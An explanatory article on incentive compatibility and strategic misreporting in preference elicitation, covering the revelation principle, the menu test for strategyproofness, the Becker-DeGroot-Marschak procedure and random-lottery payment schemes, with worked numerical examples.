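# Incentive compatibility and strategic misreporting in preference elicitation

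## When does a person gain by answering a preference question truthfully?

Preference elicitation means learning a person's preferences from their answers or choices. Economists do it in laboratories to measure attitudes to risk, governments do it when they ask residents what a cleaner river would be worth to them, and AI companies do it when they train language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). A respondent who knows that someone will act on the answers may see that a false answer would bring a better result than a true one. A procedure is incentive compatible if a truthful answer serves the respondent at least as well as any other. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972, and it became central to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules work well when people have private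 information and act in their own interest.

### Utility and the worth of a good

The simplest preference is a ranking, such as tea over coffee and coffee over water. Economists represent it with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the person likes more. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe this tea drinker as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. It is cardinal when the gaps between the numbers matter too. Her ranking alone doesn't determine whether she would choose coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and water. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as the coffee, so she is indifferent. With 100, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 50.5 on average, so she chooses it.

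Money is another way to measure the strength of a preference. A person's willingness to pay for a good is the most they would pay to get it, and their willingness to accept is the least they would sell it for. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' guide for general readers, gives the example of a piano sale. Erika would sell her piano at any price above x, her willingness to accept, and Peter would buy it at any price below y, his willingness to pay. Neither knows the other's figure. At a price p, Erika gains p − x and Peter gains y − p, for a total of y − x. Both can gain if y is larger than x, and the price only determines how they split the total.

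### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, a payment or both. Erika and Peter could use a double auction for the piano. Each names a price simultaneously, and if his is higher than hers, they trade halfway between the two. Say the piano is worth 400 to her and 600 to him. If both name their true values, the price is 500 and each gains 100. If Peter names 450 instead, the price falls to 425 and he gains 175. If he names 390, there is no sale, so he has to weigh a lower price against the risk of losing the piano. But if he understates his value only slightly, he loses only sales at prices close to that value, where he would have gained almost nothing, and he pays less on every other sale. Erika has a corresponding reason to overstate her value.

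Both therefore misstate their values, and some worthwhile sales fall through. The Academy gives the best equilibrium (a state in which neither side could do better by changing strategy alone) for values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and bids that are linear functions of those values. In that equilibrium, the piano is sold only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. It follows that 7 in every 16 pairs who could both have gained do not trade.

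Asking in a subtler way would not make those sales happen, because of a result called the revelation principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) proves. In equilibrium, people with a given preference send a certain message to a mechanism, honest or not. A second mechanism could ask for the preference directly and then send that same message on the person's behalf. Nobody would gain by lying to it, since the lie would only send a message they had already rejected, and the outcome would be the same as before. A direct, truthful mechanism can therefore match the equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no truthful mechanism with voluntary participation brings about every worthwhile sale between a buyer and a seller like these, so no other mechanism with voluntary participation does either.

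### Forms of incentive compatibility

Let t be a person's true preference, r any other report they might make, s the reports of everyone else, f the mechanism and u the person's utility. The mechanism is strategyproof if

u(f(t, s)) ≥ u(f(r, s)) for every r and every s.

Telling the truth is then a dominant strategy, so the person need not guess what the others will report. This was Hurwicz's original notion. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker condition, under which the inequality has to hold only on average over s, given the person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are truthful. Designers can satisfy it more often, but a respondent may regret an honest answer after learning what the others reported, and the guarantee depends on how accurately the designer understands what people believe.

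Both forms are weak because they require only that the truth be at least as good for the person as a lie. A survey firm that pays every respondent five euros regardless of the answer satisfies both, even though the truth earns no more than a lie. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Coarse Preference Elicitation*, adopt a strict definition to exclude such constant payments. It requires that a false report never leave the person better off, and that it leave them worse off in at least one possible outcome of the payment.

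### The menu test

A shortcut avoids checking the inequality for every possible lie. Once everyone else's reports are fixed, the outcomes a person could bring about by their own answer form that person's menu. The mechanism is strategyproof exactly when the truthful answer always gets the person their favourite item on the menu. Every lie leads to an item on the menu, and every item results from some answer, so a lie can improve on the truth exactly when the truthful answer doesn't get the person their favourite. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, credit the result to Peter Hammond, who published it in 1979. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg also used these menus in 1990. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, calls them option sets and treats the test as an alternative definition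 of strategyproofness.

In practice, a person can do no better than answer truthfully if their answer can't change which options are available to them and the truthful answer gets them the one they like best. A room draw in a student residence meets both conditions. Students choose in a fixed order, and each gets the room she ranks highest among those still free. Her list can't affect which rooms the students ahead of her have taken.

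A shop with fixed prices also gives a buyer no reason to misreport. Suppose a piano is priced at 450, and the shopkeeper asks Peter what it is worth to him and sells it at 450 if his figure is at least that. Peter's menu has two options, buying the piano for 450 or keeping his money. If his true value is 600, the truthful answer gets him the piano and a gain of 150, and no other answer gets him a lower price. If his true value is 400, the truthful answer keeps him from paying more than the piano is worth to him. Now suppose the shopkeeper instead keeps his minimum of 450 secret and charges halfway between it and Peter's figure. Peter's menu now includes the piano at any price from 450 upwards, and his answer determines which price he pays. If his true value is 600, answering truthfully means he pays 525, which is 75 more than if he had answered 450.

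A take-it-or-leave-it price gives the seller no reason to reveal her own value. Erika does better to set the price above her value, as the Academy's guide points out, because at exactly her value she gains nothing even when Peter buys. A fixed price also reveals Peter's value only roughly. At a price of 450, he buys the piano whether he answers 500, 600 or 700, so he has no reason to choose carefully among them. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure addresses this by drawing the price at random after he names his figure.

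Rewards cannot make every question worth answering truthfully. Azrieli and his co-authors consider a researcher who wants to know only which of three options a person ranks in the middle. Someone whose middle option is x may like y best and z least, or z best and y least. To encourage a truthful answer in the first case, the reward for answering "x" must bring y at least as often as any other answer would, and z no more often. In the second case, it must bring z at least as often, and y no more often. These conditions can all hold only if every answer brings the same reward, so the truth earns nothing extra. In the published version, *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) show that when people form their own beliefs about the odds of a random payment, a researcher can strictly reward truth only if the information sought is equivalent to the person's choices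 from some list of menus.

The test also assumes that everybody answers once and at the same time. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the menu has to include those later questions. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2020) studies computer programs that choose each question based on the previous answers. A respondent who understands such a program may answer falsely early on to get better questions later. Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, found that when people answer in turn, a person can gain from an untrue report even under a strategyproof rule, if the true report would mislead those who answer later about what other people want.

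### Why an answer may be untrue

A procedure that passes the menu test removes one reason for untrue answers, but other reasons remain and can produce the same data. Suppose a town council asks residents how much a new swimming pool would be worth to them each year, and announces that if it builds the pool, households that give higher values will pay a larger share of the cost. Four people answer "nothing".

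A keen swimmer writes zero on the council's form asking what she would pay for a new pool, because she expects it to be built anyway and would rather her neighbours paid. This is strategic misreporting, an untrue answer given on purpose to get a better outcome. The man next door would gladly pay 40 euros, but he writes zero because he misunderstands the rules and believes that anyone who names a sum will owe it even if the council never builds the pool. A tenant who is moving away next month has nothing at stake and carelessly writes zero to be done with the form. A newcomer who has never thought about pools also writes zero, but he would have written 30 if the form had mentioned that the next town charges 50 euros. He has no settled preference against which to judge his answer.

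These problems need different remedies. A better rule would change the swimmer's answer, and a clearer explanation would change her neighbour's. The tenant needs a reason to care. None of these would help much with the newcomer, because he forms his figure as he answers, and it depends on how the council asks the question.

A proof that truthful answers serve people best doesn't guarantee that they will answer truthfully, because misconceptions are common. Gonczarowski and his co-authors note that real participants in strategyproof mechanisms often choose strategies that theory says can only hurt them, which suggests that they do not see that the straightforward answer is safe. They avoid the word "truthtelling" because a departure from the straightforward answer need not be dishonest. (Here "truthful" describes the answer, not the person.) Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed experimental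 tests of whether such procedures work on real people and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs do not. An analyst can also mistake a truthful answer for an untruthful one because the theory left out something the person cares about.

### A private reward or a shared outcome

In laboratory experiments, a respondent's answer usually affects only their own reward. If an experimenter asks someone to name their favourite of ten chocolates and gives them the one they name, their best answer is the truth. The experimenter chooses the options, and adding a second participant doesn't change the best answer because each participant gets their own chocolate.

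When a group shares one outcome, each person's menu depends on what the others report. The rule is strategyproof only if that outcome is everyone's favourite from their own menu. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive this condition for an AI system that a group must share, and it also holds for committees.

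Under ordinary voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a truthful vote does not always get a person the best outcome available to her. Suppose nine people choose between A, B and C, and A wins ties. Four vote for A and four for B. The ninth likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes for C, A wins, and if she votes for B, B wins. Her menu, the set of outcomes her vote can bring about, is A and B, so she does better by voting for B than by voting truthfully. If she knew nothing about the others and thought each of them equally likely to vote for any of the three options, a truthful vote for C would be her best choice on average. Truthful voting can therefore be best on average even under a rule that is not strategyproof.

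The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that if a voting rule can produce more than two outcomes and voters may hold any preferences, the rule is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. A dictatorship passes the menu test, but everyone except the dictator has a menu with only one item. Choosing the dictator by lot is also strategyproof, and fairer, but the group may end up with an outcome that only one member wanted.

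A group may reasonably want to give more weight to members who care more, but a rule that does so rewards people for exaggerating how much they care. For instance, when a group averages its members' answers, a member can pull the result towards their own view by overstating it. Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain one family of strategyproof rules by counting only which side each person takes on each question, not how strongly they feel.

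Payments can restore the menu test, but they may not cover the cost of the project. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three villagers. Under a scheme that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s, the village builds if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each villager then pays the cost minus what the other two reported. The first villager can have the bridge for 30 or no bridge, and her report cannot change the 30. The other two face prices of 20 and 10. All three do best to report truthfully, provided that the payments themselves do not change how much they value the bridge. But the payments total only 60, which leaves 40 of the bridge's cost uncovered.

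## How does the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure make truth the best answer?

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) devised the BDM procedure in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* to measure utility by having people name selling prices for wagers. Researchers have since used it for mugs, snacks, petrol coupons and access to software.

### The rules

In the buying version, the respondent states the most she would pay for a good. The experimenter then draws a price at random from a range she knows in advance. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the good at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing. Her figure therefore affects whether she buys the good but not the price she pays for it.

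In the selling form, the respondent owns the good and states the least she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she sells the good for the full offer. Otherwise, she keeps it. For example, if she asks $3 for a mug and the offer is $5, she gets $5.

In the price-list form, each row shows one price, and the respondent says yes or no to buying at that price. The experimenter then draws one row and carries out the respondent's choice on it. If she says yes at every price up to $1.50 and no from $1.75 upwards, she makes the same trades as someone who stated $1.60 in the buying form. The list makes it easier to see that each answer matters only at its own price, but it reveals her value only to within one step. Clithero, Lee and Tasoff (2021), in *Supervised Machine Learning for Eliciting Individual Demand*, used a similar format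 with 55 people who had been asked not to eat for three hours and who valued 20 snacks by choosing among prices from $0 to $5.75 in steps of 25 cents.

### The proof

Let v be what the good is worth to the respondent, b the figure she states and p the price she draws. She gains v − p if she buys and nothing if she doesn't.

Suppose the buyer states a value b above her true value v. If the randomly drawn price p is at or below v, she buys at p, as she would have with a truthful answer. If p is above b, she doesn't buy, and she wouldn't have with a truthful answer either. Overstating changes the outcome only if p is above v but no higher than b. She then has to buy at a price above her value and loses p − v, whereas with a truthful answer she wouldn't have bought and would have lost nothing.

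If she understates, so that b is below v, the outcome again differs only when p is above b but no higher than v. She then goes without a good she could have bought for p, and misses a gain of v − p.

Whichever price she draws, the truth does at least as well as any other figure, so she doesn't need to know how likely each price is, and it doesn't matter how much she dislikes risk. In terms of the menu test, the draw leaves her with two options, buying the good at price p or keeping her money, and the truthful figure always gets her the one she prefers. In the selling form, asking too much can lose her a sale at an offer above her value, and asking too little can make her sell at an offer below it.

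Vassilopoulos, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018), in *Loss Aversion, Expectations and Anchoring in the BDM Mechanism*, point out that the buying form is equivalent to a Vickrey auction against one unknown bidder. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the BDM mechanism, the random price takes the place of the rival's bid.

### What a false answer costs

The proof shows that a respondent can't do better by lying, but it doesn't show how much she can expect to lose if she does. Suppose the good is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. If she answers truthfully, she has a 60% chance of buying and gains $3 on average when she buys, so her expected gain is $1.80.

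If she states $8 instead, there is a 20% chance that the price falls between $6 and $8. In that case she overpays by $1 on average, so the false answer costs her $0.20 in expectation. If she states $7, the chance of overpaying is 10% and the average overpayment is $0.50, for an expected cost of $0.05. Understating her value by the same amounts has the same expected costs.

| Stated value | Prices at which it does harm | Chance | Average loss at those prices | Expected loss |
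|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 to $6 | 20% | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| $5 | $5 to $6 | 10% | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| $6 | none | 0% | none | $0.00 |
| $7 | $6 to $7 | 10% | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| $8 | $6 to $8 | 20% | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| $10 or more | $6 to $10 | 40% | $2.00 | $0.80 |

In general, if the stated value is wrong by d and the price range has width R, the chance of a harmful price is d/R and the average loss at such a price is d/2. The expected loss is therefore

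(d/R) × (d/2) = d²/(2R),

as long as the true and stated values both lie within the range. Halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter. Beyond the top of the range, a larger error costs nothing extra. Stating $1,000 is no worse than stating $10, because she buys at every price in either case.

A careless respondent therefore loses little. In the example, a $1 error costs her an average of 5 cents, less than 3% of what she could expect to gain by answering truthfully. If she would need several minutes to work out whether the good is worth $6 or $7 to her, she may reasonably decide not to bother. Such errors have little effect on an average over many people if they are as often too high as too low. But if most people err in the same direction, perhaps because they are used to bargaining, the average will be wrong too, and the procedure gives them only a weak reason to correct their answers.

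People do make errors in one direction. Clithero and colleagues later offered the same people the same snacks at fixed prices, and people often bought a snack for 25 cents more than the value they had stated. If all prices in the range were equally likely, understating a value by 25 cents cost a person about half a cent on average, and only if the experimenters drew that question, out of 290 tasks, as the one that counted. Clithero and colleagues predicted purchases better when they used data on what people bought to correct the stated values statistically. They estimated that prices based on the corrected values would bring in about 28% more revenue than charging people the values they had stated.

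A narrower range of prices makes errors more expensive. An error of $1 costs half a cent if prices run from $0 to $100, but 25 cents if they span only $2. However, a narrow range may leave out some people's values and may influence respondents' ideas of what the good ought to cost.

### What the proof assumes

The respondent has to believe that her answer can't influence the price. If she suspects that the experimenter will look at her figure and then charge her slightly less, she would do better to understate it, as Peter did when the shopkeeper charged him halfway between his figure and a secret minimum. A fair draw doesn't prevent this if she doesn't trust it. An experimenter can reassure her by sealing the price in an envelope before she answers, or by letting her draw it herself.

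The trade also has to take place. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) studied whether people would pay more for AI-generated text that they found beautiful. The 117 participants rated texts from four language models without knowing which model wrote each one, then bid for access to the model they preferred. Karim gave them a $15 allowance and explained the BDM rules, with a random price between $0 and $15, but did not carry out the trades. Bids therefore cost participants nothing, whereas with real trades a bid that was $3 too high or too low would have cost them 30 cents on average.

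Participants had a reason to bid truthfully only if they expected a real trade when they bid. The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8% of participants bid zero, which could mean either that the text was worth nothing to them or that they didn't take the question seriously. Karim found no statistically significant relationship between how beautiful people found the text and how much they bid. But weak incentives could have hidden such a relationship, as Karim acknowledges, describing the bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivised.

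Finally, the proof assumes that the good is worth the same to the respondent whatever prices she might have drawn. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that the procedure can fail when the good is a gamble. Horowitz (2006), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods*, extended the objection to goods that are not themselves uncertain, such as a mug. A bid for a mug is still a gamble on its price, and the bidder may care about the prices she could have drawn as well as the one she did.

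Suppose a buyer would pay up to $6 for a mug in a shop. In the BDM procedure, however, each dollar that the drawn price is above the average possible price bothers her as much as losing another 25 cents. If prices run from $0 to $10, the average is $5. Paying $5.80 then feels to her like paying $6, so her best answer is $5.80. If prices run from $0 to $20, the average is $10, so prices near $6 don't bother her and her best answer is $6. Her answer depends on the experimenter's choice of range, even though she understands the procedure and isn't trying to cheat.

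### Why the price range affects answers

Experiments confirm that the range of possible prices affects bids, but the direction of the effect varies. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people judge an outcome by comparing it with what they expected. Someone who expects to get a mug would feel its absence as a loss, so she should bid more when low prices make her likely to get it. Vassilopoulos and colleagues review one experiment with chocolate that fits this theory and several with other goods, from petrol coupons to headphones, in which the effect was reversed. The reversal could come from anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. A high maximum price may also make people think of reasons why the good could be worth that much.

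To separate the two effects, the experimenters had 300 students in Athens bid for a mug commissioned for the experiment, so that the students couldn't go by a shop price. The computer drew a number instead of a price, and the experimenters varied which price each number stood for. For example, the numbers 1 to 120 stood for prices up to €12 in one version and up to €6 in another. This let them vary the highest price separately from the chance of getting the mug. They found that both expectations and the highest price affected the bids.

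In *Debiasing the Becker – DeGroot – Marschak valuation mechanism*, De Meza and Reyniers (2013) compared BDM answers with choices at a single offered price. More people took the cash instead of the item than their BDM answers had predicted, and the gap was larger among more risk-averse people. De Meza and Reyniers interpreted this as a sign that people judge outcomes against a reference point.

A change in how much people like the good can't be the whole explanation, because the range of offers also affects answers when the experimenter fixes the good's value. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe an experiment in which people named selling prices for a card worth exactly $3. The average price was about $2.68 when offers went up to $4, $3.41 when they went up to $6, and $5.45 with a wider range. Some participants may have misunderstood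 the rules, but small errors also cost them little. With offers up to $6, someone who asked for $3.41 lost less than 2 cents in expectation.

Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023), in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, offer an explanation that is consistent with the proof. They suggest that people must make an effort to work out what a good is worth to them, and that the price range affects whether the effort is worthwhile. The loss formula shows how this could work. Suppose a respondent knows only that a good is worth either $4 or $8 to her, with equal probability. If she is risk-neutral, her best answer is $6, which is off by $2 either way. With prices from $0 to $10, that error costs her an expected 20 cents, so finding out the true value is worth 20 cents to her. With prices from $0 to $100, it is worth only 2 cents. She answers truthfully in both cases, but she has less reason to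 think about the question in the second.

### Truthful answers from uninformed people

Asking more people may not correct for uninformed answers, because individual errors don't always cancel out. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) prove this using a model in which people can learn what a product is worth to them, but learning takes effort. They show that the average BDM answer can be a worse estimate of the product's average value than the best guess someone could make without asking anyone, using only what the respondents knew at the outset.

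In their counterexample, a product is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half, so its average value is always 0.5. Everybody sees a free demonstration, which is equally likely to be a fair test or a showpiece, and nobody can tell which. (The demonstration illustrates what the paper describes as a free signal.) A fair test goes well only for the people the product suits, while a showpiece goes well for everyone. People could also test the product properly, but this would cost more than 1, the most the product could be worth to them, so nobody does.

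If the demonstration goes badly for someone, she knows that the product is worth 0 to her and says so. If it goes well, she can't be sure, because a showpiece goes well for everyone, while a fair test goes well only for the half of people whom the product suits. The two kinds of demonstration are equally likely, so after a good one the product suits her with probability 2/3, and her truthful answer is 2/3. If the demonstration is a showpiece, everyone answers 2/3. If it is a fair test, half answer 2/3 and half answer 0, so the average is 1/3. The true average is 1/2, so the researcher is off by 1/6 in either case. Adding participants doesn't reduce the error, because they all see the same kind of demonstration and their errors don't cancel out.

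Camara and colleagues propose adding a bet. Before stating her own value, each respondent predicts the average value the others will state, and the researcher pays her based on her accuracy. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the researcher still uses the average stated value as the estimate.

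Betting on what others will say can give a respondent a reason to learn her own value. Suppose a product's quality affects what it is worth to everybody, and the others have all tested it. If she tests it too, she learns something about its quality, which helps her predict what they will say, and she also finds out what it is worth to her. If her value is unrelated to theirs, the bet gives her no reason to test the product, but then her error is also unrelated to theirs and tends to cancel out in the average. With large enough bets, there is an equilibrium in which the estimate is as good as if everybody had known their own value and reported it truthfully.

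There may also be worse equilibria. If nobody else tests the product, everybody may state the same rough guess, which is easy to predict without testing. The paper shows that even then, the estimate from a large sample is at least as good as the best guess made without asking anyone. It also adapts the method to committees by paying members to predict the share of votes a proposal will get.

The guarantee requires a researcher who can recruit as many people as needed and pay them without limit, since the bets have to grow with the number of participants. Camara and his co-authors leave testing the method on real people to future work. The method also works only for the average value. Suppose a new product is worth $50 more than the old one to half its users and $50 less to the other half. If none of them has tried it, they all truthfully say that it is worth nothing extra, which is correct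 on average. But they would say the same if the figures were $5 instead of $50, so a firm couldn't tell from their answers how many people would eventually pay $20 to upgrade. Camara and his co-authors prove that for questions like this, no mechanism can guarantee that in every equilibrium its estimate will be at least as good as the best guess made without asking anyone.

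## Why pay for one answer drawn at random, and when does that fail?

Researchers usually ask each person more than one question. Even if each question passes the menu test on its own, the set can fail when the researcher pays for all the answers, because how much a person values one item can depend on what else they receive.

### How paying for every answer distorts the answers

Suppose one question offers an apple or a left shoe, and the next offers a banana or the matching right shoe. A hungry respondent prefers either fruit to a single shoe. But if the researcher pays for both answers, she may choose the shoes, because a pair is worth more to her than two pieces of fruit. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that she prefers a left shoe to an apple. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2020) use this example in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* and point out that risky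 assets can also be worth more together than separately.

Ohio State University's overview of the research gives the example of someone who dislikes risk but keeps choosing a stock over a safe treasury bill, because the stocks together make a fairly safe portfolio. Suppose a researcher asks a person ten times whether she wants $4 for sure or a coin toss that pays $10 on heads, and pays for every answer. A single toss leaves her with nothing half the time. Ten tosses pay $50 on average, and they pay less than the $40 from ten safe answers only about 17% of the time. She may therefore choose the toss every time, even if she would refuse it once.

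When more than one answer is paid, a participant can also use one to hedge against another. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, describes a game in which two players each pick one of two options and earn $1 each if their picks match. One of them then earns another $1 if she correctly guesses what the other picked. If she picks and guesses according to her belief, she gets $2 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong. If she instead guesses the option she didn't pick, she gets $1 for sure. A cautious player may prefer the sure $1 and so misreport her belief.

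Earlier earnings also affect later choices. Someone who has just kept $90 of $100 in a sharing game may take risks over a few dollars that she would otherwise avoid.

Paying for every answer is incentive compatible if the respondent prefers the bundle made up of her favourite from each question to any other bundle she could pick. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), in *Incentives in Experiments*, call this condition "no complementarities at the top". The shoe example violates it because she prefers the apple and the banana when she considers each question alone, but prefers the pair of shoes to the two fruits together. A researcher can't check the condition from the answers, since someone who chooses the shoes to get the pair gives the same answers as someone who would choose each shoe on its own.

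### The random-lottery incentive

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a solution that he credited to W. Allen Wallis. Suppose a hot man likes a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once he knows he will get the swim, nobody can find out whether he prefers a shower to a beer, because he would be comparing a swim plus a shower with a swim plus a beer. If he instead ranks all three, someone can draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. He receives only one thing, so he has no reason to think about combinations.

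Experimenters apply the same idea to separate questions. The respondent answers them all, the experimenter draws one at random, and she receives what she chose in that question and nothing for the others. This is the random-lottery incentive. With three questions, the possible results might look like this for someone who prefers apples and bananas to single shoes and tea to coffee:

| Answers | Question 1 counts | Question 2 counts | Question 3 counts |
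|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | apple | banana | tea |
| Untruthful in questions 1 and 2 | left shoe | right shoe | tea |

She can never get both shoes. The experimenter draws one question and gives her the option she chose in it, so a truthful answer gets her the one she prefers. The price-list form of the BDM procedure works the same way, with each price as a separate question. Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that this form is incentive compatible as long as people never choose a gamble over one that would be better whatever happens.

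The draw also weakens the incentive to answer each question accurately. In the earlier BDM example, a $1 error cost the respondent 5 cents on average. If that were one of 50 questions, the same error would cost her a tenth of a cent on average. Some researchers save more by paying only a few participants. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) cites an experiment by Ahles and colleagues in which people stated much the same values with a 10% or even a 1% chance of payment as with certain payment. All these groups stated lower values than people whose answers had no consequences.

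Experimenters had not settled on one payment scheme in 2011. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy counted the schemes in 59 papers from that year in five leading economics journals and *Experimental Economics*. In 27 of the papers, participants did only one task. Among the other 32, experimenters paid for every task in 18 papers, for one task chosen at random in eight, for several chosen at random in four, by rank in one and for no task in one.

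### When random payment is the only scheme that works

People have preferences over apples and shoes, but the random-lottery incentive gives them a gamble over the two, so the researcher has to assume something about how people value gambles. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed that without such an assumption, no payment scheme is incentive compatible unless the experiment has only one question.

They assume statewise monotonicity, which means that a person prefers one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good on every possible roll of a die and something better on at least one. The truthful row in the table above meets this condition because it beats the untruthful row if the first or second question counts and equals it if the third counts.

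In 2018, the same three economists proved that if researchers assume only statewise monotonicity, paying for one randomly chosen question is essentially the only strictly incentive-compatible scheme.

The word "essentially" covers some minor exceptions. Suppose a researcher asks about tea or coffee, coffee or water, and tea or water. Consistent answers always reveal the person's favourite of the three drinks, so on some rolls the researcher could give her that favourite, although no question offered all three. The exact theorem, for people who are never indifferent between two options, has three conditions:

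1. On every roll, a person with consistent answers gets her favourite from some set of options, and her answers must always be enough to identify that favourite.
2. The sets that the researcher uses for payment must together reveal her favourite in every question.
3. Contradictory answers, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, must not earn the same payments as any consistent answers.

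If the questions have no options in common, the only sets that meet the first condition are the questions themselves and single options. The researcher can then add a fixed payment, such as $10 if the die lands on a certain face, but otherwise has to pay for one question drawn at random.

More schemes become possible if everyone agrees on the odds. With the three drinks, a researcher could roll a ten-sided die and give the person her favourite on a roll of 1 to 6 and her second choice on a roll of 7 to 10. If she trusts the die, she should answer truthfully, because swapping her top two drinks would lower her chance of getting her favourite. If she suspects that a roll of 7 to 10 is more likely, she should swap them. By contrast, under the random-lottery incentive, a truthful answer is best whichever question she thinks is most likely to count. Azrieli and his co-authors conclude that schemes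 that depend on known odds are not widely applicable.

Known odds also help when a researcher wants only part of someone's ranking. To learn which of three prizes a person likes least, the researcher can ask her to name it, then toss a coin to decide which of the other two she gets. If she names a different prize, she replaces a 50% chance of something better with a 50% chance of the prize she likes least. Azrieli and colleagues warn that this method relies on her believing the two chances are exactly equal.

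Asking for less information can make it harder to reward the truth. Suppose a researcher wants to know only whether x is someone's favourite, gives that person x if they say yes, and tosses a coin between y and z if they say no. A cautious person who likes y best and z least may say yes to avoid the risk of getting z. Azrieli and colleagues show that no other reward solves this for everyone. The researcher could instead reward a truthful report of the whole ranking and work out the answer from that. The same holds for many experiments that test an axiom, since a researcher usually can't reward people for truthfully revealing only whether their preferences satisfy it.

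### Holt's objection

In 1986, the economist Charles Holt pointed out that a person may judge the random draw over questions differently from the questions themselves. Suppose she prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000. A researcher offers her this choice as one of four questions, each equally likely to count, and for simplicity the other three pay nothing. If she multiplies the probabilities, choosing the sure $3,000 gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, and choosing the 80% chance gives her a 20% chance of $4,000.

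Many people would now take the larger prize, because neither option is certain any more and 20% is not much less than 25%. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about these amounts in Israeli pounds in 1979, 80% chose the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000. Someone with both preferences would take the sure sum if this were the only question, but the gamble if it were one of four, so the researcher would record the wrong preference even though the person understood the rules.

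This can't happen to someone who follows expected utility theory, because she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. If the utility of $3,000 is larger than 80% of the utility of $4,000, it is still larger after she divides both by four.

Other questions can change her answer even when they pay something. In an example from Healy, a person chooses first between a coin toss for $3 and a sure $1, then between the same toss and a sure $2, and each choice has a 50% chance of counting. Suppose she is pessimistic and treats a 25% chance as 20%, a 50% chance as 40% and a 75% chance as 55%. She values a gamble by multiplying each extra dollar by her weight for the chance of getting at least that much, then adding the results. The toss is worth 3 × 0.40 = $1.20 to her, so if she answers truthfully, she chooses the toss over $1 but not over $2.

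If she answers truthfully, she has a 75% chance of at least $2 and a 25% chance of $3, which is worth 2 × 0.55 + 0.20 = $1.30 to her. If she falsely chooses the $1 in the first question, she gets at least $1 for sure and has a 50% chance of $2, which is worth 1 + 0.40 = $1.40, so the false answer is better for her. Economists call theories that use such weights rank-dependent utility.

### Why the objection depends on multiplying the probabilities

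Both examples assume that the respondent combines the random draw of a question and the gamble that question offers into a single gamble, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2012) illustrates it with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and $2 on tails, followed by another toss for double or nothing. Someone who reduces the two tosses treats them as a single gamble with a 25% chance of $20, a 25% chance of $4 and a 50% chance of nothing.

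Suppose a respondent prefers X to Y, and a question offering X or Y has probability *a* of being drawn for payment. If it isn't drawn, she gets Z, the outcome from one of the other questions.

- By monotonicity, she prefers a draw that gives her X with chance a and otherwise Z to a draw that gives her Y with chance a and otherwise Z.
- By reduction, she values each draw in the same way as the single gamble with the multiplied probabilities.
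- She therefore prefers the single gamble aX + (1 − a)Z to the single gamble aY + (1 − a)Z.

The last line is independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one a person prefers. Expected utility theory assumes it. Someone who reverses her choice between $3,000 and $4,000 violates independence, so she must violate monotonicity or reduction. If she satisfies reduction, she violates monotonicity, and the random-lottery incentive may fail. If she doesn't satisfy reduction, she can violate independence and still answer every question truthfully.

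A respondent who does not reduce the compound lottery to a single set of odds may treat each question as if it were the only one. Or she may replace the gamble inside each question with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount she likes exactly as much. If the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,900 to her, she is choosing between a one-in-four chance of $3,000 and a one-in-four chance of $2,900, so she chooses the $3,000.

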